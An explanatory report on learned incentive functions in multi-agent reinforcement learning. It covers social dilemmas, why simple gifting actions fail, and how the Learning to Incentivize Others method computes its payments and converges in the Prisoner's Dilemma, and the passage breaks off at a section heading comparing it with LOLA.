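# Learned incentive functions in social dilemmas and the cost of using them

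## What is a learned incentive function, and what problem is it for?

A learned incentive function is a rule that a learning agent uses to reward other learning agents based on their actions, and that it adjusts with experience. The agents are computer programs that learn by reinforcement, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, with a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). The wider family of methods in which agents reward or penalise each other is now called "peer incentivization", as in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026).

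Such payments are meant for social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. A shared fishery is a familiar human example. The spread of AI assistants has made the problem more pressing among machines. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competent assistants, each acting rationally for its own user, can produce a poor result for the users as a group.

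### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest example has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the payoffs below in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, and Yang and colleagues reused them. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
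| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting always gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating would: 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of −3 against a defector. But cooperating always raises the other player's payoff by 2. Together, the players lose 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. In a single round, mutual defection is nevertheless the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

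*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) separates two motives for defecting. Greed means preferring to exploit a cooperator rather than cooperate with one (0 beats −1), and fear means preferring mutual defection to being the lone cooperator (−2 beats −3). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, but a game needs only one to count as a social dilemma, provided that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, beats being exploited, and beats an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (here −1 against an average of −1.5).

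### How independent learners come to defect

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward. Reward from the environment, rather than from another agent, is called extrinsic reward. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. The agent chooses its actions using a rule with adjustable parameters, called its policy. In the simplest version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the policy is a single number, the probability of cooperating. The agent tries to increase its return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted so that they count for less. Foerster and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.96 per step, so a reward ten steps away counts for about two thirds as much as an immediate one.

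Most of the work on incentive functions uses policy-gradient learning. The agent plays an episode, looks at what return followed each action, and shifts its parameters so that actions followed by a high return become more probable relative to the rest. In symbols the update is

θ ← θ + β · Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, π(aₜ | oₜ) for the probability of the action taken at step t given the observation, and Gₜ for the return from that step onwards. The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to move θ to make that action likelier. The learning rate β sets the size of the step.

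When several such learners share an environment, each learner's rewards depend on the actions of all of them. This setting is called a Markov game. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of the environment, even though that environment keeps changing as they learn.

A short calculation shows where this leads. Let *p* be a player's own probability of cooperating and *q* the other player's. From the table, the player's expected payoff per round is

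−2 + 2*q* − *p*

The term 2*q* can raise the player's payoff by as much as 2, but the other player controls it. The player's own policy controls only −*p*, so the gradient points towards less cooperation at every value of *p* and *q*. Both players follow it to *p* = *q* = 0 and get −2 each, although they would each get −1 at *p* = *q* = 1.

In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) proved a version of this for a whole population. With suitable constants, their payoffs are those in the table plus 3, so the differences between payoffs are the same. In episodes of two rounds, an agent's probability of cooperating, *x*, changes on average at the rate −4β*c* *x*²(1 − *x*)², where *c* is the cost of cooperating (here 1). This rate is negative for every *x* strictly between 0 and 1, and the population ends in pure defection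 whether agents keep the same partner throughout or draw a new one each round.

Independent learners can do badly even when they remember the last round and so can retaliate. Foerster and colleagues gave their agents this memory, and over 50 training runs the independent learners averaged −1.98 per round. Two agents playing tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, would have averaged −1.

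Selfish learning does not always end in defection, as two 2026 papers show. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 selfish learners, each with one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. When all had the same learning rate, the population converged to unconditional defection. When the rates varied widely around the same average, it converged to a forgiving form of tit-for-tat with nearly the best possible payoffs, because the slow learners kept reciprocating long enough for reciprocity to become profitable. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) trained agents that could adapt to a partner within an episode. Agents that met only each other collapsed into mutual defection, while agents that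 spent half their episodes with fixed, randomly drawn partners learned to cooperate. Both results depend on a suitably varied population and on repeated play in which partners can reciprocate. Where these conditions are missing, cooperation requires some other change to the learners' gradients.

### Paying another learner

Suppose player 1 gives player 2 a reward of 1.5 each time player 2 cooperates. Player 2's expected payoff becomes −2 + 2*q* + 0.5*p*, so the same selfish learning rule that used to lower *p* now raises it. Player 1 also benefits, because it gains 2 and gives up 1.5 each time player 2 cooperates. Player 1 is the incentiviser, an agent that gives rewards to other agents to change what they learn to do. Player 2 is the recipient, a learning agent that adds the rewards it is given to its own.

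Someone who could read the payoff table chose the figure of 1.5. An agent in a larger game has no such table, and the right reward may depend on who did what, and where. Yang and colleagues therefore replace the fixed number with a function, in practice a neural network. It takes the incentiviser's observation and the actions of all the other agents as input, and outputs one reward for each of those agents. A recipient's total reward at any step is its extrinsic reward plus whatever the others give it. An agent cannot use its own function to reward itself.

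A LIO agent has a policy that chooses its actions and a separate incentive function that sets the rewards it gives to other agents. The policy learns in the usual way from extrinsic reward and any incentives the agent receives. The agent adjusts its incentive function according to how the incentives it gives change the recipients' learning and, through that, its own extrinsic reward. The cost of giving incentives applies only to the incentive function, because the policy does not decide what to give. In the older approach, called gifting, giving a reward is one more action for the policy to choose. All agents in a game may both give and receive incentives. LIO is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its behaviour with regard to how it changes what other agents learn.

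An incentive function acts directly on the partner, unlike a change to an agent's own reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a built-in dislike of unequal outcomes, including a penalty for being ahead that they liken to guilt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector is ahead by 3. If the guilt penalty is more than a third of that lead, exploiting a cooperator becomes worse than cooperating. But defecting is still better against a defector, and in this game one agent's guilt term gives a partner without it no reason to cooperate.

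A shared team reward is another remedy. If both players receive the sum of the two payoffs, each does best by cooperating, which removes the dilemma. But someone must be able to impose that reward, and Yang and colleagues object that self-interested parties may not adopt it and that training on it scales badly to large populations. It also weakens the link between an agent's actions and its reward, since an idle agent receives as much as a busy one and neither can easily tell which actions helped.

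### Escape Room and Cleanup

Yang and colleagues devised Escape Room as a test that is harder than it looks. In Escape Room(*N*, *M*), there are *N* agents and three places: a start, a lever and a door. The door opens only while at least *M* agents are at the lever, with *M* smaller than *N*. An agent loses 1 for going to the lever and receives 10 for going through the open door, which ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after five steps. An agent that changes places while too few are at the lever also loses 1, even if it goes to the door, and an agent that stays put gets 0. The highest possible total is 9 with two agents, one of them at the lever (10 − 1), and 8 with three agents, two of them at the lever (10 − 2).

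Escape Room is harsher than the Prisoner's Dilemma in one respect. Both prisoners are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but in Escape Room the agent at the lever ends with −1, when it could have had 0 by never moving. The episode ends before it can take a turn at the door, so it loses by cooperating unless the agent at the door shares some of its 10. If that agent gave it 2, the agent at the lever would end with 1 and the agent at the door with 8.

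Cleanup is closer to a video game. In Hughes and colleagues' version, five agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Waste gradually builds up in a body of water elsewhere on the map. Apples appear more slowly as the waste increases, and stop appearing above a certain level. Every episode begins just above that level, so no apples appear until an agent cleans the water. Cleaning earns no reward, and any agent in the orchard can collect the apples that result. Economists would call the clean water a public good, because all the agents can benefit from one agent's work.

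For LIO, Yang and colleagues shrank the game to maps of 7×7 and 10×10 squares with episodes of 50 steps. They also fixed the direction agents face, so an agent cannot fire its cleaning beam from among the apples and has to walk to the river to clean it. This sharpens the conflict between cleaning and eating, but there are also far fewer agents than in the original, so each has fewer others to leave the cleaning to.

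*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of fast test environments, shows how badly independent learning can fail in Cleanup. In its version, at least three agents must clean before apples grow. Learners that pursued only their own reward had an average return of 0, and a fully shared reward raised it to about 970. The best result, about 1,780, came from a compromise in which an apple picked by another agent counted half as much to a learner as one it picked itself. Runs with the compromise varied a good deal, but its lead over the fully shared reward is wide and fits the complaint that a team reward makes it hard to tell which agent earned what. Like the team reward, the compromise is a fixed formula applied to all agents, whatever they do; no agent has learned whom to reward or for what. Cleanup is still used to test newer systems, including the five language-model agents that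 *OpenSocialJax* (2026) places in it.

Letting agents pay one another leaves two questions open in both games. The first is how an agent can learn what to pay when a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. The second is how the agent should account for the cost of its payments. If payments cost it nothing, it may hand out rewards that serve no purpose. If they cost too much, it may learn to stop paying before the recipient has learned to cooperate, because the cost is clear from the first episode and the benefit comes later.

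## Why does a simple "give reward" action often fail?

The obvious way to let one learning agent reward another is gifting, which adds a "give reward" action to the agent's existing actions. The agent then learns when giving is worthwhile through ordinary reinforcement learning. Lupu and Precup named and first studied this approach in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

In Lupu and Precup's version of the "give reward" action, giving takes up the agent's turn. Yang and colleagues built gifting agents to compare with LIO and let them move and give in the same step, so an agent with three places to go and one partner has six actions to choose from. In both versions, the agent has to learn for itself how gifts can be useful.

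### How the credit goes astray

Yang and colleagues explain the difficulty using the two-agent Escape Room, where going through the door earns 10 and going to the lever costs 1. Suppose agent A can give 2 to agent B, and sees B's choice before making its own. Early in training, B sometimes goes to the lever by chance. A can then go through the door and either give B 2, for a return of 8, or give nothing, for a return of 10. Because B has already gone to the lever, giving only lowers A's return, so the policy-gradient rule makes giving less probable.

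The gift raises B's total for going to the lever from −1 to 1, so B becomes slightly more likely to go there in later episodes. After enough of these updates, B would open the door almost every time and A would be much better off. But the rule credits an action only with rewards that follow it in the same episode, so A's higher returns in later episodes are credited to whatever A does in those episodes, including giving nothing.

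Extending the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma calculation shows the size of the problem. Again, *p* and *q* are the probabilities that a player and its partner cooperate. If the player gives 1.5 with probability *g* whenever the partner cooperates, its expected payoff per round becomes

−2 + 2*q* − *p* − 1.5*gq*

The slope of this payoff in *g* is −1.5*q*, which is never positive, so the player learns to give less. The partner's expected payoff is −2 + 2*p* − *q* + 1.5*gq*, and its slope in *q* is 1.5*g* − 1, so the partner learns to cooperate when the player gives more than two thirds of the time. The player would benefit from that cooperation through the term 2*q* in its own payoff, but its learning rule treats *q* as fixed.

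Suppose each episode is one round, the partner's learning rate is 0.01 and *q* is 0.5. A player who always gives in one episode earns 0.75 less on average than one who never gives, but *q* ends up 0.015 higher, which earns the player 0.03 more in each later round. The player needs 25 more rounds to make up the loss, and its return for the episode includes none of them. Weighting future rewards more heavily does not help, because the return stops at the end of the episode.

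A gifting agent can succeed by luck if its partner learns quickly enough while the agent is still giving at random. In Yang and colleagues' tests, gifting agents sometimes solved Escape Room, but their results varied widely from run to run.

### Why gifts disappear in equilibrium

Even agents that understood the game perfectly would have no reason to give if they played it only once. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues proved this in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021). They considered games in which all agents choose once, at the same time. In their zero-sum gifting, each agent *i* chooses a gift *g*ᵢ of zero or more along with its ordinary action. The agent loses the whole gift, and the other *N* − 1 agents share it equally. Gifts therefore change agent *i*'s payoff by

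σᵢ = −*g*ᵢ + (1/(*N* − 1)) · Σ *g*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other agents. Added up over everyone, these changes come to zero, so gifts move reward around without creating any.

Their lemma is that any action with a positive gift is strictly dominated by the same action without the gift, meaning that the agent gets a higher payoff by leaving out the gift whatever the others do. If the other agents' choices are fixed, agent *i*'s payoff from the original game and the gifts it receives are the same whether or not it gives. Only the term −*g*ᵢ differs, so leaving out the gift raises the agent's payoff by exactly *g*ᵢ.

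An agent that gives gifts could gain by stopping, so all gifts are zero in any Nash equilibrium where agents do not randomise. Wang and colleagues also show that gifting neither adds nor removes such equilibria, so mutual defection remains the only one in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

The result depends on agents being free to withhold the reward. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, but lets the players first sign a contract that makes a defector give the other player 1.5 in reward. If only one defects, both end with −1.5, so cooperating is better by 0.5 whatever the other player does. These transfers also sum to zero, but they follow automatically from the players' actions.

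Christoffersen and colleagues then trained agents on versions of the dilemma with two, four and eight players. The agents ended up at the poor equilibrium when they could make gifts in an extra step after the game, but reached the highest possible total reward when they could propose and accept contracts.

### How gifts can still help in Stag Hunt

Gifts may still affect which equilibrium learning agents reach, if the game has more than one. Wang and colleagues tested this in Stag Hunt, where two players each choose to hunt a stag together or forage alone:

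| | Other hunts | Other forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 2, 2 | *r*, 1 |
| **Forage** | 1, *r* | 1, 1 |

Wang and colleagues set *r*, the payoff for hunting alone, to −2 (low risk), −6 (medium risk) or −10 (high risk). Both players hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both foraging. But hunting is the better choice only if the partner's chance of hunting is above 75% at low risk, 87.5% at medium risk or about 92% at high risk. Learners whose partners start out less likely to hunt than this tend to end up foraging.

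Wang and colleagues calculated how learners' strategies would change if they followed the exact gradient of their expected payoff. Gifting enlarged the basin of attraction for hunting, which is the set of starting points from which learning leads to that equilibrium, at all three risk levels. Larger gifts enlarged it more.

They then trained agents that did not know the payoffs. The agents used deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate how much reward each action will bring. Gifts were worth 10. The table gives the share of 1,024 runs, each from a random start, that ended with everyone hunting.

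| Version of Stag Hunt | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk, three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Medium risk, four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Medium risk, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most where hunting alone carried the largest penalty. The drop at low risk is small enough that it could be due to chance, though Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions made exploration harder. Even with gifts, nearly four in five two-player runs ended without both players hunting. The gifts were also temporary. In one run that began with frequent giving, the agents gave less and less, and ended up hunting without giving anything.

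The larger basin must come from the payoff that givers lose. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the improvement to lower risk, since a gift of 10 more than makes up for a lone hunter's loss at medium risk. But in a single round, the partner chooses its gift without knowing what the recipient will do, so a forager is just as likely to receive it as a hunter. On average, the gift makes hunting no more attractive relative to foraging, and gifts received cancel out of the exact-gradient calculation.

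Exact-gradient learning changes an action's weight in proportion to the action's probability times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the agent's average. For example, suppose an agent at medium risk hunts without giving 40% of the time, forages without giving 20%, hunts and gives 20%, and forages and gives 20%, and its partner does the same. Leaving out gifts received, hunting without giving has a payoff of −1.2 and foraging without giving has a payoff of 1, but giving lowers the agent's average to −4.3. Both actions gain weight because their payoffs are above that average. Hunting gains more (0.4 × 3.1 against 0.2 × 5.3) because the agent already does it twice as often.

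Without the option to give, the same two-to-one preference for hunting would start to shrink. Learning to stop giving can therefore push an agent that already prefers hunting further towards it. The deep Q-networks learn by a different rule, so this may not explain all of their improvement.

### Ten agents in an orchard

Lupu and Precup's original study used Harvest, a game about sharing a resource that can run out. Ten agents move around a grid and earn 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster near other apples, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent can also fire a tagging beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Lupu and Precup added a gifting beam with the same range, which splits a gift of 1 equally among all the agents it reaches.

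They compared three rules for paying for gifts:

- **Zero-sum:** the giver loses 1 for each gift, and can give as often as it likes.
- **Fixed budget:** the giver has 40 to give away in each episode, and gifts do not reduce its own reward.
- **Refilled budget:** the giver starts with nothing to give, and gains 1 for every two apples it collects.

An agent cannot keep any of its gifting budget for itself, and the gifts add reward to the game. With ten agents, a fixed budget can add as much as 400 reward per episode. Lupu and Precup warn that large budgets could draw agents away from the task.

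Wang and colleagues' lemma does not apply when players give from a budget, because giving no longer lowers the giver's reward. But a budget does not solve the credit problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma calculation above, the cost term disappears and the slope in *g* becomes zero, so the player has no reason either to give or to stop giving.

For about the first 1,000 episodes, agents did equally well under all three gifting rules and without gifts. Then they became greedier. Without gifts and under both budget rules, returns collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500 as the agents used up the apples. Under zero-sum gifting, returns dipped only briefly and settled at their final level near episode 2,500, almost 2,000 episodes before the rest. The other agents eventually recovered by tagging each other often enough that the orchard could support those still in play.

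However, agents gave less and less under every rule, until they had almost stopped. Agents with budgets still chose the gift action occasionally, but only as a way to wait once they had nothing left to give. Lupu and Precup attribute the decline to self-interest, since each agent does best by accepting the others' gifts and spending its own time collecting apples.

They attribute the gain mainly to agents learning to aim, not to generosity. Early in training, agents act largely at random, so they often give by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, an accidental gift reduces the agent's reward by 1 if anyone is in range. The agent can avoid this loss by tagging whoever is in front of it, so it learns to aim the tagging beam long before apples become scarce. The firing rates support this explanation. For most of the period when the other groups were collapsing, zero-sum agents fired about a quarter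 as often as agents without gifts, but kept more of their rivals out of the game.

Lupu and Precup also think that gifts slowed the growth of greed. They took agents saved at different points in training and ran them with both beams switched off. Between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, zero-sum agents harvested more sustainably than the others, sometimes leaving isolated apples unpicked, although they too eventually became greedy. Their rate of giving levelled off during the same period, which Lupu and Precup read as a sign that the agents were using gifts to encourage restraint.

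That evidence is weaker because it rests on timing. A test in which the giver lost 1 but nobody received it would have separated the effect of the gift from the effect of the penalty, but Lupu and Precup compared only the three rules and a group without gifts. They suggest that budgets failed to help because a giver with a budget gets no reward or penalty for giving, and so learns the beam's range more slowly than a zero-sum giver, which gets immediate feedback whenever its beam reaches someone.

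### Later tests of gifting

Later researchers have mostly used gifting as a baseline for their own methods, and it has done poorly. Phan, Sommer and colleagues ran zero-sum and refilled-budget gifting 20 times each for *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024). In a Prisoner's Dilemma of 150 rounds, both ended in mutual defection, as did learners without gifts.

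Phan and colleagues also tested gifting in the Coin game, where an agent earns 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. Gifting agents did about as well as random play with two agents and worse than random play with four. In Harvest with 12 agents, gifting was slightly better than learning without gifts, but returns rose and then gradually fell as the agents turned to tagging each other. With six agents, gifting made little difference.

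*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in agents that use simulated quantum circuits instead of neural networks to estimate the value of each action. Each gift was worth 1, and agents with a budget could give away 10 per 50-round episode. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, zero-sum agents quickly stopped giving and ended in mutual defection, while agents with a budget cooperated only briefly.

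Zero-sum gifting also failed in Kölle and colleagues' Stag Hunt, where agents did not learn to hunt after seeing their partner do so. The small gifts may be part of the reason, since Wang and colleagues found that riskier versions of the game needed larger gifts.

Repeated play could make giving worthwhile, because ordinary reinforcement learning could credit a gift with any reward the partner returned before the episode ended. Wang and colleagues note that repeated games can have new equilibria in which an agent's choices depend on whether it has received a gift. But agents can't learn that giving is worthwhile until someone starts reciprocating, and they need to be able to tell who gave. In Lupu and Precup's Harvest, all agents look alike. Kölle and colleagues' agents see each other's last move in the game but not the decision to give.

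Gifts that reduce the giver's own reward can help for a while even when nobody repays them within the episode, as they did in Harvest and Stag Hunt. But ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no reason to keep giving such gifts. The agent has a reason only if its own update includes the effect of its gift on what the recipient learns.

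## How does Learning to Incentivize Others choose its rewards?

LIO gives an agent the reason to pay that gifting lacks. It divides training into rounds of two episodes, with the recipients' learning in between, and adjusts the payments according to what the incentiviser earns in the second episode. One round of Yang and colleagues' procedure goes as follows:

1. The agents play an episode, and their incentive functions make payments during it.
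2. Each recipient updates its policy using its extrinsic reward plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play a new episode with their updated policies.
4. Each incentiviser adjusts its incentive function to raise its extrinsic return in the new episode, minus α times the payments it made in the first.

The next round starts from the updated policies and incentive functions. An agent that both gives and receives payments carries out both updates.

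### The formulas

Let *i* be an agent in its role as incentiviser and *j* an agent in its role as recipient. In Escape Room, all agents commit to their actions and disclose them before anyone pays, so a payment can depend on what the recipient has just chosen. Agent *i*'s payment to agent *j* at step *t*, written *m*ᵢⱼ(*t*), is an output of agent *i*'s incentive function, whose adjustable parameters are ηᵢ. The recipient's total reward is

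*r*ⱼ(*t*) = *e*ⱼ(*t*) + Σᵢ *m*ᵢⱼ(*t*)

where *e*ⱼ(*t*) is its extrinsic reward and the sum runs over all the other agents.

Yang and colleagues built the network so that every reward lies between zero and a maximum, which they set to 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup. An agent can therefore reward others but cannot penalize them. The maximum has to be large enough to outweigh what a recipient loses by cooperating, so whoever sets up the agents must roughly estimate that loss beforehand.

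After the first episode, the recipient takes an ordinary policy-gradient step:

θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + β · Σₜ *G*ⱼ(*t*) ∇ log π(*a*ⱼ(*t*) | *o*ⱼ(*t*))

Here θⱼ and θ̂ⱼ are the recipient's old and new policy parameters, and β is again its learning rate. The rewards it receives from other agents affect the update only through the return *G*ⱼ(*t*), so it learns just as it would if they came from the environment.

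The agents then play the new episode. A hat marks anything that belongs to it, so *ê*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s extrinsic reward at step *t* of the new episode. Agent *i* adjusts ηᵢ to increase

*J*ᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ *ê*ᵢ(*t*) ] − α · *L*ᵢ

where E stands for the expected value under the updated policies and γ for the discount factor. *L*ᵢ is the incentive cost, the discounted sum of the absolute payments that agent *i* made in the first episode:

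*L*ᵢ = Σₜ γᵗ Σⱼ |*m*ᵢⱼ(*t*)|

Yang and colleagues use absolute values rather than squares, say, so that the cost is in the same units as reward. At α = 1, giving an incentive of 2 counts against the incentiviser as much as losing 2 in reward from the environment. Incentives that agent *i* receives from others do not appear in *J*ᵢ, because the agent's policy already learns from them.

### From a payment to a return

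To improve *J*ᵢ, the incentiviser has to know how its return in the new episode depends on ηᵢ. The dependence is indirect, since ηᵢ affects the payments, the payments affect the recipient's new policy, and the new policy affects what agent *i* earns. The chain rule of calculus splits this into two factors for each recipient. With *R*ᵢ as shorthand for agent *i*'s expected extrinsic return in the new episode,

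d*R*ᵢ/dηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ · (∂*R*ᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ)

The first factor describes how a change in the incentive function would have changed the recipient's policy. It comes from differentiating the recipient's update:

∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ = β · Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ⱼ(*t*) | *o*ⱼ(*t*)) · (∂*G*ⱼ(*t*)/∂ηᵢ)ᵀ

The second factor describes how a change in the recipient's policy would change the return of agent *i*, the incentiviser. It is the usual policy-gradient formula, except that it combines the recipient's actions with the incentiviser's return.

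Suppose agent B goes to the lever in the first episode of the two-agent Escape Room, and agent A pays it 1.5. A slightly larger payment would have raised B's return for going there, so B's new policy would go to the lever slightly more often. In the new episode, A can collect 10 at the door if B is at the lever, so A updates its incentive function to pay more for going to the lever. If A had paid B for going to the door, B would have become more likely to go there again, leaving nobody to hold the door open for A. The same calculation would therefore lower that payment.

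Automatic differentiation software can multiply these factors if programmers write the return in the new episode as a function of θ̂ⱼ and keep θ̂ⱼ in the program as a formula containing ηᵢ. The work grows in proportion to the number of agents. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the result a hyper-gradient because it is the gradient of an update that is itself a gradient.

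The first factor also shows why recipients must explore. It adds up only the actions that the recipient took, so a large reward for an action that nobody tries has no effect on anyone's learning. Yang and colleagues therefore have each agent, with probability ε, pick an action uniformly at random instead of following its policy. They lower ε steadily during training but keep it above zero. In the three-agent Escape Room, it ends at 0.3, so each of the three places keeps at least a 10% chance of being chosen.

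*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) used gradients to learn a reward function before LIO did so in 2020. Its single agent learned an additional reward for itself that improved its performance on the original task. In LIO, one agent learns the reward function and another receives the reward, so the reward function and the recipient's policy are trained for different objectives.

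### Why LIO plays a second episode

Agent *i*'s extrinsic return in the first episode cannot show whether the rewards it gave other agents worked, because those agents have not yet learned from them. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* contrasts such rewards with messages, which can change what the receiver does in the current episode.

Yang and colleagues chose online cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation fits a model to some of the data and tests it on the rest. In the online version, the learner updates on one stretch of experience and measures the result on the next. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, used it to let a single agent tune settings such as its discount factor while it learned to play Atari games. Their gradient has the same two factors as LIO's, with the discount factor in place of the incentive function.

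In LIO, the updated policies themselves must generate the second stretch of experience, so that it measures how the incentives affected the agents' learning (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*). Earlier single-agent methods did not require this.

The method can skip the second episode by reusing the first and giving more weight to actions that the new policies make more likely. Yang and colleagues tried this in an asymmetric Escape Room, where only one agent can leave by the door and only the other can pull the lever. The agent at the door earned less than with the two-episode method, its results varied more, and it gave larger incentives than necessary. The result comes from one small game, but it is consistent with the reasoning that reweighted old experience is a noisy substitute for observing the new policies.

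The second episode adds computation to each round of training. Yang, Wang and colleagues offset this by reusing the second episode of one round as the first episode of the next.

Even with a new episode, LIO measures only the start of a reward's effect. Yang, Wang and colleagues point out that the incentive function would ideally stay fixed until the recipients had finished learning, and be evaluated only then, but that would take far too many episodes. LIO instead evaluates it after one learning step, which leaves out any benefit the incentiviser gets from the recipient's changed behaviour after the new episode.

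### Why the policy does not pay

Yang and colleagues charge the cost to the incentive function because the policy does not decide what to give. Charging the policy could also discourage useful behavior, since the policy cannot change the payment rule but can change how often it applies. For example, a Cleanup agent's incentive function might pay a partner for cleaning only when the agent is in the orchard. If the payments reduced the policy's reward, the policy could avoid them by staying out of the orchard, even though the agent pays the cleaner so that it can pick apples there. With the cost in *J*ᵢ instead, the agent can respond to it only by changing what it pays.

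The gradient of the cost is much simpler than that of the benefit because the rewards an agent gives are direct outputs of its incentive function. The agent can calculate exactly how each parameter affects them without estimating how other agents learn. This is one reason the cost can suppress these rewards before their benefit appears.

The rewards a player gives are not subtracted from the reward that trains its own policy, so the policies' training rewards add up to more than the environment supplied. If both prisoners cooperate and give each other 1.5, each policy trains on −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, although a real exchange of 1.5 each way would leave both players at −1. Only the incentive function's objective counts a given reward as a loss, and it counts the full amount only if α is 1.

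### The Prisoner's Dilemma by hand

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The proof is short because it assumes exact gradients and agents with no memory of earlier rounds. They label the two step sizes α and β, but in this report β remains the recipient's learning rate and κ is the step size of the incentive function.

Let *p* be the incentiviser's probability of cooperating and *q* the recipient's. The incentiviser pays *m*_C when the recipient cooperates and *m*_D when it defects. The recipient's expected payoff per round is then

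−2 + 2*p* − *q* + *m*_C *q* + *m*_D (1 − *q*)

Its slope in *q* is *m*_C − *m*_D − 1. The game goes on indefinitely with discount factor γ, which multiplies every expected payoff by 1/(1 − γ), so the recipient's update is

*q̂* = *q* + (β/(1 − γ)) · (*m*_C − *m*_D − 1)

The recipient moves towards cooperation exactly when the reward the incentiviser gives for cooperating exceeds the reward it gives for defecting by more than 1, the amount a player gains by defecting. This threshold does not depend on *p*, so it is the same however the incentiviser itself behaves.

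For the incentiviser, the extrinsic payoff per round after the update is −2 + 2*q̂* − *p̂*, which rises by 2 for each unit of *q̂*. Raising *m*_C by one unit raises *q̂* by β/(1 − γ), and raising *m*_D by one unit lowers it by the same amount. Multiplying the two factors gives the incentive updates:

*m*_C ← *m*_C + 2κβ/(1 − γ)²

*m*_D ← *m*_D − 2κβ/(1 − γ)²

In each round of training, the gap between the payments widens by 4κβ/(1 − γ)². This amount is positive and does not depend on *p*, *q* or the current payments, so the gap must eventually exceed 1, whatever its starting value. From then on, the recipient cooperates more and more. The same holds with the roles reversed, so both agents end up cooperating.

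Yang and colleagues include the rewards that the incentiviser receives from its partner in this calculation, but these cancel out. They depend on the incentiviser's own action and are the same whether or not the partner cooperates, so they don't affect how much the partner's cooperation is worth.

For example, suppose episodes last a single round (γ = 0), β = 0.01 and κ = 1, both payments start at zero, and *q* starts at 0.5. The gap then grows by 0.04 in each round of training and reaches 1 after 25 rounds. During those rounds the recipient is still learning to defect, and *q* falls to 0.37. It then rises, reaching 1 after 82 rounds. Cooperation falls at first because the incentiviser's early payments are too small to change the direction of the recipient's learning.

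By that point *m*_D has fallen to −1.64, so the incentiviser is fining the recipient for defecting. The proof allows negative payments, but the neural network that Yang and colleagues trained cannot make them. If *m*_D stays at zero, the gap widens half as fast and *q* falls to about 0.25 before it recovers. The conclusion still holds, provided that the maximum payment is above 1.

The proof has no cost term, so its incentiviser maximises its return with no deduction for the rewards it gives, which corresponds to α = 0. Under the formulas, it would keep raising *m*_C even after the recipient always cooperated, because larger rewards carry no penalty. Yang and colleagues also set α to 0 when they trained agents on this game. The result therefore shows that LIO can discover whom to reward and for what, but leaves open whether an agent that bears the cost would still do so.

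The other simplifications matter less to the argument, but they limit where it applies. In this game the slope in *q* is the same at every value of *q*, so even a recipient that never cooperates gets the full push towards cooperation once the gap exceeds 1. A recipient that learns from sampled episodes would get no push until it cooperated by chance. Yang and colleagues don't prove convergence for Markov games in general. Every agent changes its policy and incentive function while the others are changing theirs, and each change in payments alters the game that the agents are learning to play.

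### How LIO differs from LOLA

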